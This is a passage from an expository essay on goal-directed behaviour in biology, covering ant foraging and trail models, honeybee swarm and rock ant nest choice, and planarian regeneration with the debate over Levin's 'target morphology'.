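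A forager almost always searches until it finds a seed and then goes straight home, so foragers return sooner when seeds are plentiful. Just inside the nest, they meet ants waiting to go out, and the more often these meetings happen, the sooner the waiting ants leave. Greene, Pinter-Wollman and Gordon (2013), in *Interactions with Combined Chemical Cues Inform Harvester Ant Foragers' Decisions*, found that only the smells of a forager and food together stimulate foraging.

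Prabhakar, Dektar and Gordon (2012), in *The Regulation of Ant Colony Foraging Activity without Spatial Information*, turned this into a model. It divides time into short, equal slots and updates the rate at which ants leave in each slot:

αₙ = max(αₙ₋₁ − qDₙ₋₁ + cAₙ − d, α_min)

Here the rate αₙ is the expected number of ants that leave in slot *n*. Each of the Aₙ ants that return with food raises the rate by *c*. Each of the Dₙ₋₁ ants that left in the previous slot lowers it by *q*, because one fewer ant is waiting at the entrance. The term *d* makes the rate fade when few ants come back. The rate never drops below α_min, since a few ants leave even when none return. The actual number that leave, Dₙ, varies randomly around αₙ.

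In their simulations, Prabhakar and colleagues set *d* to zero and *q* to 0.05. Above the minimum, the rate then settles where the two effects cancel, at qD = cA. If *c* is also 0.05, one ant leaves for each ant that returns. If ants suddenly stop returning, the rate falls by about 5% per slot and halves in about 14 slots. It recovers just as gradually when they start returning, and real colonies also take time to recover.

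The researchers tested the model with 62 field trials. In each one, they stopped foragers from returning to the nest for about three minutes, then let them back in. They fed the observed returns into the model and chose the value of *c* that best reproduced the departures in that trial. The average relative error was 0.60, where zero is a perfect match, and the worst trial had an error of 4.9. The model follows the rise and fall of foraging much better than it predicts exact numbers.

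Choosing *c* separately for each trial also makes the fit look better than a real prediction would. To test the model more strictly, the researchers averaged *c* from two of a colony's trials and applied it to that colony's other trials. This changed the error by about 15%. Random variation between runs of the model changed the error by 13% when foraging was slow, but by less than 3% when foraging was fast.

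Departures also followed returns more closely in the simulations than in the real colonies, which suggests that something is missing from the model. Prabhakar and colleagues mention the weather and the shape of each nest as possible factors.

The field trials also help to show that the colony matches its effort to the rate at which foragers return, rather than to the food supply itself. While the researchers were holding foragers back, fewer ants went out to collect seeds, even though there were just as many outside. The rate of return is usually a good sign of how much food there is. Even when the food supply hasn't changed, cutting back may be sensible if foragers fail to return, since in nature something may have eaten them.

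### When the entrance collapses

More recent fieldwork has shown that this regulation also depends on the shape of the nest. For *Nest Entrance Architecture and the Regulation of Foraging Activity*, Gordon (2025) excavated the entrances of 19 nests. Some had several tunnels to the surface, but in every nest all the tunnels led to one entrance chamber, so foragers from different trails meet there. If no foragers return, those in the chamber will wait for three minutes, but after eight they tend to go deeper into the nest.

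In dry years, the wind can blow away the loose soil and leave a crater where the entrance chamber was. Some colonies then forage from two separate chambers, one on each side of the crater. In one such colony, Gordon removed the foragers returning along one trail, and this had no effect on the number leaving along the other. The colony still regulated its foraging, but apparently in two independent halves. The result comes from two trials with a single colony, so it is hard to know how general it is.

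Losing the chamber could leave a colony less able to limit water loss, but Gordon found no significant effect on survival. Of 35 colonies whose entrances had collapsed in August 2019, five had died a year later, compared with 11 of 94 whose entrances had not collapsed. The damage was worse in 2023, when heat and drought cracked open the surfaces of at least 40 nests. Gordon found piles of dead or dying ants at 22 of them.

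### Food on one day, water on another

Foragers lose water in the dry air, but the colony gets water from the fats in the seeds they bring home. On drier days, foragers lose more water to collect the same amount of food. The colony can put off foraging on those days because it can store seeds for many months.

Gordon, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Harvester ant colonies differ in collective behavioural plasticity to regulate water loss*, followed 95 colonies between 2016 and 2021 and compared their foraging on the driest and most humid days of each year. About 40% of the colonies consistently foraged less on dry days. About 20% always foraged at least as much on dry days as on humid ones.

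A colony in the first group seems to put food first when the air is humid and water first when it is dry. This results from the balance between two influences on each forager, so no ant has to compare the colony's needs. Conditions in the entrance chamber stay fairly constant, so a forager can find out how dry it is outside only by going out. If it loses a lot of water on one trip, it is less likely to leave on another. Meeting ants with seeds makes it more likely to leave.

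That balance seems to depend on the workers' bodies. Workers from colonies that cut back foraging on dry days tolerate water stress less well than workers from colonies that don't. In other field experiments, ants given dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the nervous system, foraged more. So the apparent priority can shift even when the food supply and the weather stay the same. The humidity at which colonies cut back also varies from year to year.

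An earlier study found that colonies that forage less on dry days produce more offspring colonies. If the trait is heritable, natural selection could favour it. Foraging less on dry days could then have the function of saving water, even though no ant represents that aim.

### Choosing between two bridges

Argentine ants lay scent trails of a chemical called a pheromone as they walk, and other ants tend to follow these trails and add to them. An ant can therefore influence another that passes minutes later, without the two ever meeting. Biologists call this stigmergy, a kind of coordination in which individuals affect one another through traces they leave in a shared environment.

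Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and their colleagues studied how ants choose paths in the laboratory, using a bridge with two branches between a nest and an open area or a food source. In *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the Argentine ant* (1990), the branches were equally long. The ants used both at first. Then one branch happened to get slightly more traffic, its scent grew stronger, and most of the ants ended up on it. The branch they favored varied from trial to trial.

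The researchers described an ant's choice with a formula. If *A* and *B* are the strengths of the two trails, measured by how many ants have already used each branch, then the probability that the next ant takes branch A is

P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / [(k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ]

The number *k* represents how readily ants enter a branch with no scent on it. The larger *k* is, the more traffic it takes to influence their choice. The number *n* sets how sharply they respond to a difference between the trails. Values of about *k* = 20 and *n* = 2 matched the experiments well.

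Suppose 60 ants have used branch A and 20 have used branch B. The probability that the next ant takes A is 80² / (80² + 40²) = 6,400 / 8,000, or 0.8. This is higher than A's 75% share of the traffic so far, so A's share will tend to grow. If *n* were 1, the probability would be 0.67, and A's share would tend to shrink.

The number of ants that have already crossed also affects the next ant's choice. If 12 ants have used one branch and 8 the other, the leading branch has 60% of the traffic, but the next ant has only a 57% chance of choosing it. With 60 and 40 ants, the branch's share is still 60%, but the chance rises to 64%. When the difference between the branches is small, the leading branch's share starts to grow once about 40 ants have crossed in total. Before that, the colony has little preference for either branch, and afterwards a small lead tends to become a large one.

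*Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)* notes that models could reproduce whole networks of trails even though it was still unknown how single ants move and respond to pheromone on a trail. Ants may need to know very little about the paths. In *Do Ants Need to Estimate the Geometrical Properties of Trail Bifurcations*, researchers programmed small robots to wander and avoid obstacles. The robots could not detect a fork, but they still behaved much like Argentine ants at forks of different shapes.

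### How a colony finds the short branch, and how it misses it

In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron, Deneubourg and Pasteels (1989) used a bridge with one branch twice as long as the other. In most trials, the ants came to prefer the short branch without any ant having to compare the two lengths.

Suppose that ten ants set out along each branch at the same time. The ten on the short branch reach the far end first. When they turn back with food, the far end of the short branch has scent from ten ants and the far end of the long branch has none, because the other ants are still on their way. The formula gives each returning ant a probability of 30² / (30² + 20²), or about 0.69, of taking the short branch again. The short branch's early lead then grows as a random lead does on equal branches.

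Goss and colleagues also tried giving the ants only the long branch at first and adding the short one after 30 minutes. A few ants used the new branch, but the colony stayed on the long one.

The formula shows how hard it is for the colony to switch. If 20 ants have used the long branch when the short one opens, the next ant has a 1 in 5 chance of trying the short one. If 500 have used it, the chance is about 1 in 680. The formula leaves out evaporation, but the ants on the long branch keep renewing their trail while the scent on the short one stays weak. Positive feedback, which usually helps the colony find the short path, therefore keeps it on the long one.

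Some ants can correct this mistake. In *Trails and U-turns in the selection of a path by the ant Lasius niger*, Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that black garden ants often turn back on a long branch when it leads them away from the direction they need to go. This weakens the old trail's influence and can let a colony switch to a short branch that opens later. The flexibility comes from each ant's own knowledge of direction, which the scent doesn't supply.

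Argentine ants can also abandon a trail that leads to harmful food. In *Ants evade harmful food by active abandonment*, researchers let them establish trails across two bridges to sugar water, then replaced the sugar water at one bridge with a palatable mixture containing poisonous boric acid. The ants abandoned the harmful food. An established trail can therefore break down, but ants may have no reason to leave a needlessly long trail if the food is good.

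If we assume that an Argentine ant colony seeks the shortest path, we correctly predict most of the trials in which both branches are open from the start, but we predict wrongly when the short branch opens late. The colony is like the ball that stops in a hollow halfway down a hill, because nothing in it responds to how much shorter its route could be. There is a better case for saying that the colony seeks food, since it gets food by either branch. But to predict which branch it will use, we also need to know which one opened first and how many ants have already crossed it.

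## How honeybee swarms and rock ants choose a nest

An ant colony can collect food along two paths at once, but a honeybee swarm has only one queen and must move into a single home. When a hive becomes overcrowded in spring, several thousand workers leave with the queen and hang in a cluster nearby. Over the next few days, several hundred of the oldest bees search for tree cavities, find a dozen or more, and settle on one. The queen plays no part in the choice. A bad choice can kill the colony. Smithsonian's *The Secret Life of Bees* explains that bees can't store enough honey for the winter if the cavity is too small, or fight off invaders if the entrance is too wide.

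### From the first scouts to take-off

The biologist Martin Lindauer described the main stages of this process in the 1950s. In *Group decision making in swarms of honey bees*, Seeley and Buhrman (1999) repeated his observations with labelled bees and video cameras and confirmed his findings.

Scouts fly out in all directions. A scout that finds a cavity assesses its volume, entrance size and height above the ground. If she commits to the site, she returns to the cluster and performs a waggle dance, repeatedly running forward while shaking her body and then looping back to the start. Other bees can work out the site's location from the forward run. The better the site, the longer she dances (List and colleagues, 2009). Bees that follow the dance inspect the site, and some return to dance for it too, so support for a good site builds as new dancers recruit others.

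However, a scout tends to dance for less time after each visit, and eventually she stops, even if the site is excellent. This amplifies differences in quality between sites. Suppose a scout's first dance has 60 circuits for an excellent site and 30 for a mediocre one, and each later dance is 15 circuits shorter. She dances 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 150 circuits in total for the excellent site and 30 + 15 = 45 for the mediocre one, so a first dance that is twice as long leads to more than three times as much advertising. Because their dances get shorter, bees that found a mediocre site early eventually stop advertising it, unlike the Argentine ants that keep renewing their scent on a needlessly long path.

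Scouts respond to how many other scouts they meet at a site. Once there are enough of them (a quorum), they return to the cluster and make a high-pitched sound called piping, which prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles. *Moving without a purpose*, an experimental study of how swarms find their way, points out that piping can begin while some scouts are still dancing for other sites. A bee can detect a quorum without leaving the site, but she would have to survey the whole cluster to know that every dancer agreed.

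Thomas Seeley, a biologist at Cornell University, has tested how well swarms choose nests on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine and New Hampshire. The island has no native honeybees and no big trees, so researchers' nest boxes are the only good homes available. In one experiment, swarms could choose between four mediocre boxes and one excellent box. They chose the excellent one in 80% of trials, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Seeley and Buhrman (2001), in *Nest-site selection in honey bees*, attribute this sort of success to parallel processing. Many scouts can thoroughly investigate different sites at the same time, even though no scout knows all of them.

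### Stop signals between rival scouts

Dancing and fading can separate a good site from a bad one, but they might leave the scouts split evenly between two equally good sites. Seeley, Visscher and colleagues found in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (2012) that scouts also stop one another from dancing. One bee butts her head against a dancer and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. Biologists already knew this "stop signal" from foraging, where bees that have met an attacker at a food source use it to stop others from advertising that source.

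The researchers first filmed 40 dancers close up on two swarms. Of these, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals, and they stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after the signals began. A single signal usually had no immediate effect. If signals and stopping both simply became more likely as a dance went on, long dances should have started to attract many signals around the middle. But in 109 dances the researchers recorded on three more swarms, signals were concentrated near the end of long dances as well as short ones. The researchers did not produce any signals themselves, so it remains possible that a dancer who is about to stop attracts more of them.

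To see which scouts were signalling to which, researchers gave two swarms, one at a time, a choice between two identical boxes. They marked visitors to one box with pink paint and visitors to the other with yellow. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 signals from scouts of the other colour and only 24 from scouts of their own. Scouts for each site were therefore inhibiting scouts for the other, which is called cross-inhibition. Once piping began, dancers received 185 signals from the other colour and 210 from their own, because the signals were now shutting down dancing in general.

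If stop signals are mainly for rivals, they should be rarer when there are no rivals. In two more swarms that had only one box, 26% of dancers received stop signals before piping began, compared with 66% when there were two boxes. After piping began, the figures were 86% with one box and 77% with two. These differences are large, but they come from only two swarms in each condition. And because the paired boxes were identical, the experiment can't show whether scouts from a better site give more stop signals.

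### How a swarm breaks a tie, or waits

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed a model based on these observations. Let *A* and *B* be the proportions of scouts committed to two sites, and let *U* = 1 − *A* − *B* be the proportion still uncommitted. Leaving out random variation, support for site A changes at the rate

dA/dt = γ_A U + ρ_A U A − α_A A − σ_B A B

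- γ_A U is discovery: uncommitted scouts find site A by themselves and commit to it.
- ρ_A U A is recruitment: scouts dancing for A win over uncommitted scouts, so it depends on how many there are of each.
- α_A A is abandonment: scouts lose interest in A without any outside influence.
- σ_B A B is cross-inhibition: scouts committed to B stop scouts dancing for A, who then become uncommitted.

The equation for B is the same with the letters swapped. Pais and colleagues gave each site a value *v* and set both γ and ρ to *v* and α to 1/*v*. Scouts therefore discover better sites and recruit to them faster, and abandon them more slowly. The strength of the stop signals, σ, is the same for both sites. The full model adds random variation to γ, ρ and α because scouts judge sites imperfectly.

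When the two sites have equal value, the model swarm breaks the tie only if σ is above

σ* = 4v³ / (v² − 1)²

This critical strength is about 3.6 for v = 2, 1.7 for v = 3, and 0.9 for v = 5. The better the two sites are, the less inhibition the swarm needs to pick one of them at random.

It isn't obvious why stop signals should help here, because they cost both sides the same number of scouts. If we subtract one equation from the other, the signals cancel, and the lead D = A − B changes at the rate

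dD/dt = (vU − 1/v) D

A small lead therefore grows only if *U* is greater than 1/v². Stop signals increase *U* by sending scouts from both sides back to the uncommitted pool. The side that is slightly ahead has more dancers to recruit them.

When σ = 3, an even split between two sites of value 3 would leave about 16% of scouts uncommitted. A lead grows if more than 11% (1/9) are uncommitted, so the tie is unstable, and the swarm ends up with about 74% of scouts committed to one site and 15% to the other. At the same σ, an even split between two sites of value 2 leaves 23% uncommitted, which is less than the 25% needed for a lead to grow, so the tie persists.

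This deadlock can be useful. The uncommitted scouts are still free to search, and in one of Pais and colleagues' simulations, a swarm stuck between two poor sites chose a better third one when it appeared. But a swarm can't wait indefinitely, since its bees live on the honey they ate before leaving the hive. Pais and colleagues suggested that it could gradually strengthen its stop signals to break the tie. In our example, raising σ from 3 to 4 would leave half the scouts committed to one site and a quarter to the other. There is little evidence yet that swarms do this, because the known rise in stop signals comes after piping has begun. In the equations, no amount of stop-signalling will break the tie if both sites have a value of 1 or less.

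Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*, designed a network of artificial agents with the same ability to respond to how good the options are, as well as to which is better. The evidence that real swarms wait when both sites are poor is still indirect. The swarms that found the excellent box among four mediocre ones presumably held off from choosing a mediocre one, but a simpler explanation is that recruitment to the mediocre boxes was slow enough for recruitment to the excellent one to overtake it.

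When one site is only slightly better than another, strong stop signals can make a majority for either site stable, so early luck may decide which one the swarm chooses. In the model, the difference in value needed to prevent this grows roughly in proportion to the average value of the sites. This resembles Weber's law in psychology, by which people need a bigger difference to tell two heavy weights apart than two light ones. Stronger inhibition increases the required difference further. It also leaves fewer scouts committed at any one time, so the swarm saves energy but pools fewer judgements.

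The model also has trouble with more than two sites. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, showed that with Pais and colleagues' settings, a swarm can never break a tie between three or more equally good sites. This is because scouts for a third site silence more dancers from whichever of the other two groups is larger, which reduces its lead. Reina and colleagues fixed this by letting scouts from better sites give more stop signals and by varying how much time scouts spend signalling compared with acting on their own. Even then, the amount of signalling needed to break a tie grows with the square of the number of equal sites. This might not matter much in a forest, where a dozen cavities are unlikely to be equally good.

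### How closely a swarm resembles a brain

When a monkey has to judge whether dots on a screen are moving left or right, separate groups of neurons build up evidence for each answer, and the first group to reach a threshold determines the choice. A standard description of such decisions is the drift-diffusion model, which tracks the lead *x* of one answer over the other:

dx = a dt + c dW

Here *a* is the strength of the evidence, *c* is the amount of noise, and dW is a small random step. The decision comes when *x* reaches +z or −z. A higher threshold *z* makes the decision slower but more accurate. If *a* and *c* are both 1, a threshold of 1 gives the wrong answer 12% of the time. Doubling the threshold reduces this to 2%, but the average decision takes two and a half times as long. No other procedure is faster for the same rate of errors.

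Marshall, Dornhaus and colleagues (2009), in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*, compared this neural model with models of ants and bees choosing nests, in which scouts correspond to neurons and a quorum to the threshold. They found that a colony could also reach the best possible compromise between speed and accuracy if scouts for one site directly converted scouts for the other.

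In real swarms, a stop signal makes a rival scout uncommitted but doesn't convert her. Seeley and colleagues also found a problem with direct conversion. If scouts abandon sites even at a low rate, a swarm facing two equal sites gets stuck in a permanent tie, because the larger group always has more scouts to lose to the smaller one. In their models, stop signals broke the tie only when scouts aimed them at rivals, not when they gave them to everyone regardless of site.

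The stop-signal model's organisation more closely matches that of another model of the brain, by the psychologists Marius Usher and James McClelland. In their model, groups of neurons inhibit each other and gradually lose the evidence they have built up, much as scouts lose interest in a site. But the proof that the swarm's method is optimal does not hold for the stop-signal model. Pais and colleagues found that, at some settings, their model decided faster without making more errors when a majority for the worse site could also be stable. That would be impossible if the version without this extra stable state were already optimal.

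Laboratory tasks also usually reward only the correct answer, whereas a swarm has to live in whatever site it chooses. If two sites are equally good, there is no correct answer and deliberating further wastes time. The drift-diffusion model works badly here because *a* is zero, so *x* wanders until it happens to reach a threshold. In the stop-signal model, any small lead that one good site has over another grows by itself.

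### Whether rock ants have consistent preferences

Rock ants (genus *Temnothorax*) choose nests in a similar way but without dancing. A scout that accepts a new nest leads other ants to it one at a time. In at least one species, scouts wait longer before doing this if the nest is poor. When enough ants have gathered at the new nest, scouts start carrying the rest of the colony there.

Scouts don't need to compare nests for the colony to choose the better one. In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson and colleagues (2011) proposed that each ant either accepts the nest it is in or keeps searching. Suppose scouts are equally likely to find a good nest and a mediocre one, and they accept the good one on 80% of visits and the mediocre one on 40%. Two-thirds of them will eventually accept the good nest, and recruitment can then turn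 this majority into a consensus.

If a colony has a real preference between two nests, an irrelevant third option should not change it. For example, nest A might be dark but have a wide entrance, while nest B has a narrow entrance but lets in light. Ants like darkness and narrow entrances, so neither nest is clearly better. A third nest, the decoy, is as dark as A but has an even wider entrance. Because the decoy is worse than A, no ant should choose it, and it should not affect the choice between A and B. Yet people and many other animals often shift towards A in such cases, apparently because A looks good next to the decoy.

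Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt offered whole colonies of rock ants a decoy nest and found that it did not shift their preference between the other nests. According to *Ants more rational than humans* (2009), a university press release, the researchers did not conclude that people are stupider than ants. Pratt suggested to Scientific American that colonies benefit from how little their members know. Most ants know of only one nest, so they have nothing to compare it with, and the decoy can't make another nest look better.

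Failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none, but a comparison with single ants makes the result more convincing. In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Takao Sasaki and Pratt (2011) tested both colonies and lone ants. The lone ants changed their preferences when there was a decoy, and the colonies did not. So we can use a colony's earlier choices to predict which of two nests it will choose, even with a decoy present, but we can't do this for a lone worker. In this limited sense the colony has preferences, and they are more consistent than those of its individual ants.

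However, the comparison may be unfair to the workers. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) acknowledge in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* that a worker rarely has to choose a nest alone and did not evolve to do so.

Colonies don't always choose better than lone ants. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* summarises earlier experiments in which lone ants, but not colonies, chose badly when there were too many options. Colonies were also better than lone ants at telling two similar nests apart, but worse when the difference was obvious. They may do worse on obvious choices because recruitment amplifies early choices and so can spread a few scouts' mistakes, which a lone ant would avoid by checking both nests.

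### Fast decisions and split swarms

A good decision-maker should spend less time on a choice that matters less. If two nests are almost equally good, picking the worse one does little harm, so it makes sense to choose quickly. People tend to take longer when options are similar, and so do lone rock ants. But *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* found that colonies choose faster between similar nests than between nests that differ more in quality.

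A quorum saves time too, because the group can act before everyone agrees. A lower quorum saves more time but makes it more likely that a few scouts with poor judgement will choose the nest. A bee swarm that acts early also risks taking off while its scouts still favour different sites. The scouts guide the other bees to their new home, so two equally large groups of guides could split the swarm in the air.

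Silencing the dancers after piping begins probably reduces this risk. It cuts down dancing for every site, including the chosen one, and keeps the scouts on the cluster until it takes off. It can't help if the two sides are still evenly matched, which is one reason breaking ties matters so much to a swarm.

Rock ants can repair a split more easily than honeybees because they walk to their new home. If the colony divides between two nests, an ant that visits both can compare them and help reunite the colony in the better one. Experiments by Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik add to the evidence that single ants can still compare nests, although some researchers had argued that ants lost this ability because the colony does the comparing for them.

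## How flatworm cells rebuild a body to a set shape

If someone cuts a planarian, a small flatworm, into several pieces, each piece regrows what it lacks and reshapes what it has left until it is a smaller worm with normal proportions, and then growth stops. According to *Modeling Planarian Regeneration*, biologists have tried almost every conceivable cut, and most end in a complete worm. A head piece must grow a tail, a tail piece a head, and a middle piece both. Planarians therefore pass the test of reaching the same outcome by different routes about as clearly as any system in biology. A tail piece starts without a brain and grows one, so the brain can't be directing the repair.

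### Replacing what is missing

*Positional Information and Stem Cells Combine to Result in Planarian Regeneration* describes the two main components of regeneration. Stem cells called neoblasts, which can become any cell type, produce the new tissue. Muscle cells provide information about position, because different genes are active in muscle in different parts of the body. Cutting the worm resets this pattern. Miliard, Moreno and colleagues (2025) note in *egal-1 and microtubules promote regeneration polarity in planarians* that within two days the muscle of a tail piece switches on the genes typical of the missing front end and confines the rear-end genes to the back. The neoblasts then produce cells that fit the new pattern.

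Young cells often have to migrate to the organ they will join. When researchers switched off the gene *map3k1*, eye cells matured before they reached the eye, and the worms eventually developed tumours (*map3k1 is required for spatial restriction of progenitor differentiation in planarians*, 2026).

The worm detects when some organs are missing, but not others. *Planarian stem cells sense the identity of the missing pharynx* (2021) compared the pharynx, the worm's feeding tube, with the eye. Removing the pharynx makes stem cells divide more, and drugs that block this division prevent the pharynx from regrowing. Removing an eye does not increase stem cell division, and the eye regrows despite the drugs. The worm constantly makes new eye cells to replace old ones, at the same rate whether or not the eye is there.

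An organ can also stop growing at the right size without anything measuring it. Suppose an eye gains ten cells and loses a tenth of its cells each day. It will level off at 100 cells, where gains and losses are equal. If someone removes it, the new eye will have 50 cells after about a week and will again level off at 100.

Worms might still need to gauge how much of the body they have lost. *Learning about loss* discusses a protein that might help them do this, follistatin, whose gene stays active longer at wounds where more tissue is missing. But a later study, *Cellular and Molecular Responses Unique to Major Injury Are Dispensable* (2019), concluded that planarians can regenerate without the responses that occur only after a large loss.

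### Making a head or a tail

A wound on a piece cut from the middle of the worm can produce either a head or a tail, depending on which way the wound faces. The choice involves a family of signalling proteins called Wnts. Stückemann, Cleland and colleagues found that Wnt signalling is strongest at the tail and weakens towards the head (*Antagonistic Self-Organizing Patterning Systems Control Maintenance and Regeneration of the Anteroposterior Axis*, 2017). The gradient maintains itself through feedback, and the systems that pattern the head and the tail suppress each other.

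Every wound switches on *wnt1*, a gene that promotes tail growth, in nearby muscle. Wounds that face forwards also strongly activate *notum*, whose protein blocks Wnt signals, letting a head grow. Both genes respond within about six hours. If researchers block Wnt signalling inside the cells, heads grow in place of tails, and even uncut worms sprout heads around their edges.

The gradient and the *notum* switch explain how a small difference between two wounds grows into a head at one end and a tail at the other. They don't explain how muscle cells at a wound respond to the direction it faces, and Miliard and colleagues say the core mechanism is still unresolved. Their experiments show that the final outcome can be more reliable than the early signals. When they switched off a gene called *egal-1*, *notum* became active at rear-facing wounds in 13 of 15 worms. This would be expected to produce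 a second head, but the worms grew normal heads and tails. Drugs that break down microtubules, part of a cell's internal scaffolding, also activated *notum* in the wrong place, but the new tail tissue didn't develop as a head.

Electrical signals affect the choice too. Every cell maintains a voltage across its membrane by controlling the flow of charged particles, and channels called gap junctions let those particles pass directly between neighbouring cells. Connected cells can therefore influence one another's voltage over long distances. In a normal planarian, cells near the head are relatively depolarised, meaning the voltage across their membranes is smaller than in the tail.

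Voltage influences whether a head forms. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* (2016) reports that a drug that depolarised the tissue produced worms with two heads, while SCH-28080, which has the opposite effect, produced worms with none. Gap junctions offer a way for one end of the worm to affect the other. How this fits with Wnt signalling is less clear, partly because much of the genetic work uses one planarian species and much of the electrical work uses another.

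### The worms that kept two heads

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, and his colleagues found that briefly blocking the gap junctions could give planarians a second head permanently. Durant, Morokuma and colleagues in Levin's laboratory later asked why the same treatment seemed to leave most worms unaffected (*Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, 2017).

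The researchers took genetically matched worms, cut off their heads and tails, and kept the middle pieces in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, for the first two or three days. The pieces then regenerated in spring water until day 21. Of nearly 600 pieces, 25% grew a head at each end, 72% became normal-looking worms, and about 3% became shapeless and eyeless.

When the researchers cut both heads off 100 of the two-headed worms, all 100 grew two heads again in plain water. Worms could regrow both heads repeatedly over several months. The drug octanol leaves the tissue within about a day, so it can't have been acting directly on the regrowth after later cuts.

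The researchers cut 155 worms that looked normal after octanol treatment. They did this in plain water, up to eight weeks after the treatment, and 23% grew two heads. The rest still looked normal, but they could also produce two-headed worms when cut again. A second dose of octanol led to about the same proportion, with 24.5% of 439 worms growing two heads. Two neighbouring pieces of one worm could develop differently, so the outcome wasn't already fixed for the whole animal.

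If about a quarter of the single-headed worms change at each cut and none change back, then of 100 treated worms, 75 will look normal after the first cut, 56 after the second, and 42 after the third. Someone who examined the worms only after the first cut would think the treatment had failed in three-quarters of them.

Durant and colleagues report that untreated planarian pieces of the size they used never grow two heads by mistake, although very small pieces sometimes do. In a different experiment by Levin's laboratory, two-headed worms appeared after a trip to space, and critics argued that such worms are less rare than the laboratory had assumed. In *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration*, the laboratory replied that it had kept many thousands of worms of this species over 17 years, and that chance would explain the result only if about one in 15 cut worms grew two heads.

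The researchers also looked for a hidden difference in the normal-looking worms. The tails had no head tissue and no activity of an early head gene. A tail gene was active as normal, and stem cells were in the usual places. But a dye that responds to voltage showed that the tails were unusually depolarised, much like heads. This is suggestive, though the dye reveals only the outer layers of cells. The researchers also concentrated on worms that later grew two heads, so the comparison doesn't show whether the other normal-looking worms had the same voltage.

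The next experiment gives better evidence that voltage matters. The researchers cut 102 two-headed worms and treated them with SCH-28080. 34% grew back with one head, and they kept regrowing one head through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102 worms that received only the solvent grew two heads again. When normal-looking worms received the drug after a cut, only 1 of 100 grew two heads. SCH-28080 is known to suppress head growth, which could explain fewer heads while the drug is present, but the lasting return to one head is harder to explain by suppression.

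### Levin's case for a stored target

Levin uses the term "target morphology" for the body shape at which growth and remodelling stop. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he compares this shape to a set point that can be rewritten while the underlying machinery stays the same, much as a thermostat's dial can be turned without rewiring the thermostat. On his account, a brief change in electrical signalling can alter the shape that a worm rebuilds without altering its genes.

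The best evidence that flatworm cells rebuild a body to a set shape is that a worm's present body can differ from the one it will make after a cut. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015), a brief dose of octanol after decapitation caused one planarian species to grow heads shaped like those of other species, without a change in its genes. Levin also points to deer, in which a wound to an antler can lead to an extra branch at the same place in later years, even though the deer has shed the original antler.

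Levin's *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (2024) describes a developing body as moving through a space of possible shapes towards a target. It calls this a metaphor and says its practical benefit is to encourage researchers to use methods from the behavioural sciences. Like Dennett's intentional stance, the description is meant to be judged by what it helps people predict or discover.

A researcher who thinks of body shape as a memory might suspect that the drug had changed the memory in the normal-looking worms but not yet their bodies, and would cut the worms again to find out. That researcher might also try to reverse the change with a brief electrical treatment, rather than by finding and repairing a faulty gene. A researcher who thinks only about which parts the drug has damaged has little reason to study worms that seem fine.

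### Several stable states instead of a target

Critics can accept all of these results and still deny that the worm stores a target. A temporary disturbance can move a system from one stable state to another, where it then stays, even if it stores no target. A light switch, for example, stays down after someone presses it.

To see how this could work in a worm, let *x* describe the tissue at a rear-facing wound, with negative values for a tail and positive values for a head. Suppose that

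dx/dt = x − x³ + p

where *p* is an outside push, such as a drug. This is an illustration and not a model of real planarian chemistry. Without a push, *x* settles at −1 (a tail) or +1 (a head), and zero is the ridge between the two. If *x* starts at −1, a push of 0.3 moves it only to about −0.79, and it goes back when the push ends. A push of 0.5 that lasts for more than about five units of time carries it over the ridge. It then continues to +1 by itself and stays there, until an equally strong push in the other direction brings it back.

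To explain the normal-looking worms, the model must also include their voltage, which is part of their state along with their anatomy. Suppose that after a cut, voltage determines how far *x* starts from the ridge, and random variation shifts it slightly either way. If a normal piece starts four standard deviations on the tail side, only about one in 30,000 will grow a second head. If a depolarised tail moves the starting point to 0.67 standard deviations, a quarter will. That distance was chosen to produce the correct 25%, but the example shows how a worm can look normal and have a fixed chance of growing a second head at every cut.

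Published models partly explain how this could work. *Bioelectric memory* (2015) showed mathematically that a cell with the right ion channels can have two stable voltages, so voltage alone could preserve a trace of a past event. *Continuum percolation theory of epimorphic regeneration* (2017) modeled a growing cluster of cells and obtained an arbitrary target shape as a stable state. In that model, weakening the connections between cells changes the resulting shape, much as octanol does in worms.

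Durant and colleagues explain their results similarly. They propose that a signal travelling from head to tail normally makes the rear end develop as a tail. Octanol interrupts the signal, so head and tail development compete, and the outcome is random. If a tail wins, it is depolarised and continues to block the signal, so the same competition can happen after the next cut. No part of this mechanism compares the worm's body with a stored shape.

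Levin doesn't reject stable states. *Does Evolution Have a Target Morphology?*, which he wrote with Fields, describes evolution and development as searches through a landscape with several of them. A thermostat is also a dynamical system, and we can describe it with equations and still correctly say that it has a setting. So the stable-states reply doesn't prove that planarians lack goals, but it does remove one reason for thinking that they represent them, since a body plan can persist and be switched without any representation of the whole body.

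### Where the two accounts come apart

Cells often leave departures from the usual body shape uncorrected, which is evidence against the idea that they compare the body with a stored target. MIT News reports that researchers produced planarians with extra eyes, which connected to the brain and worked normally, and that the worms kept them. A defender of the target account could say that the experiment rewrote the target to include the extra eyes. But if any shape that persists counts as the new target, the account no longer predicts anything.

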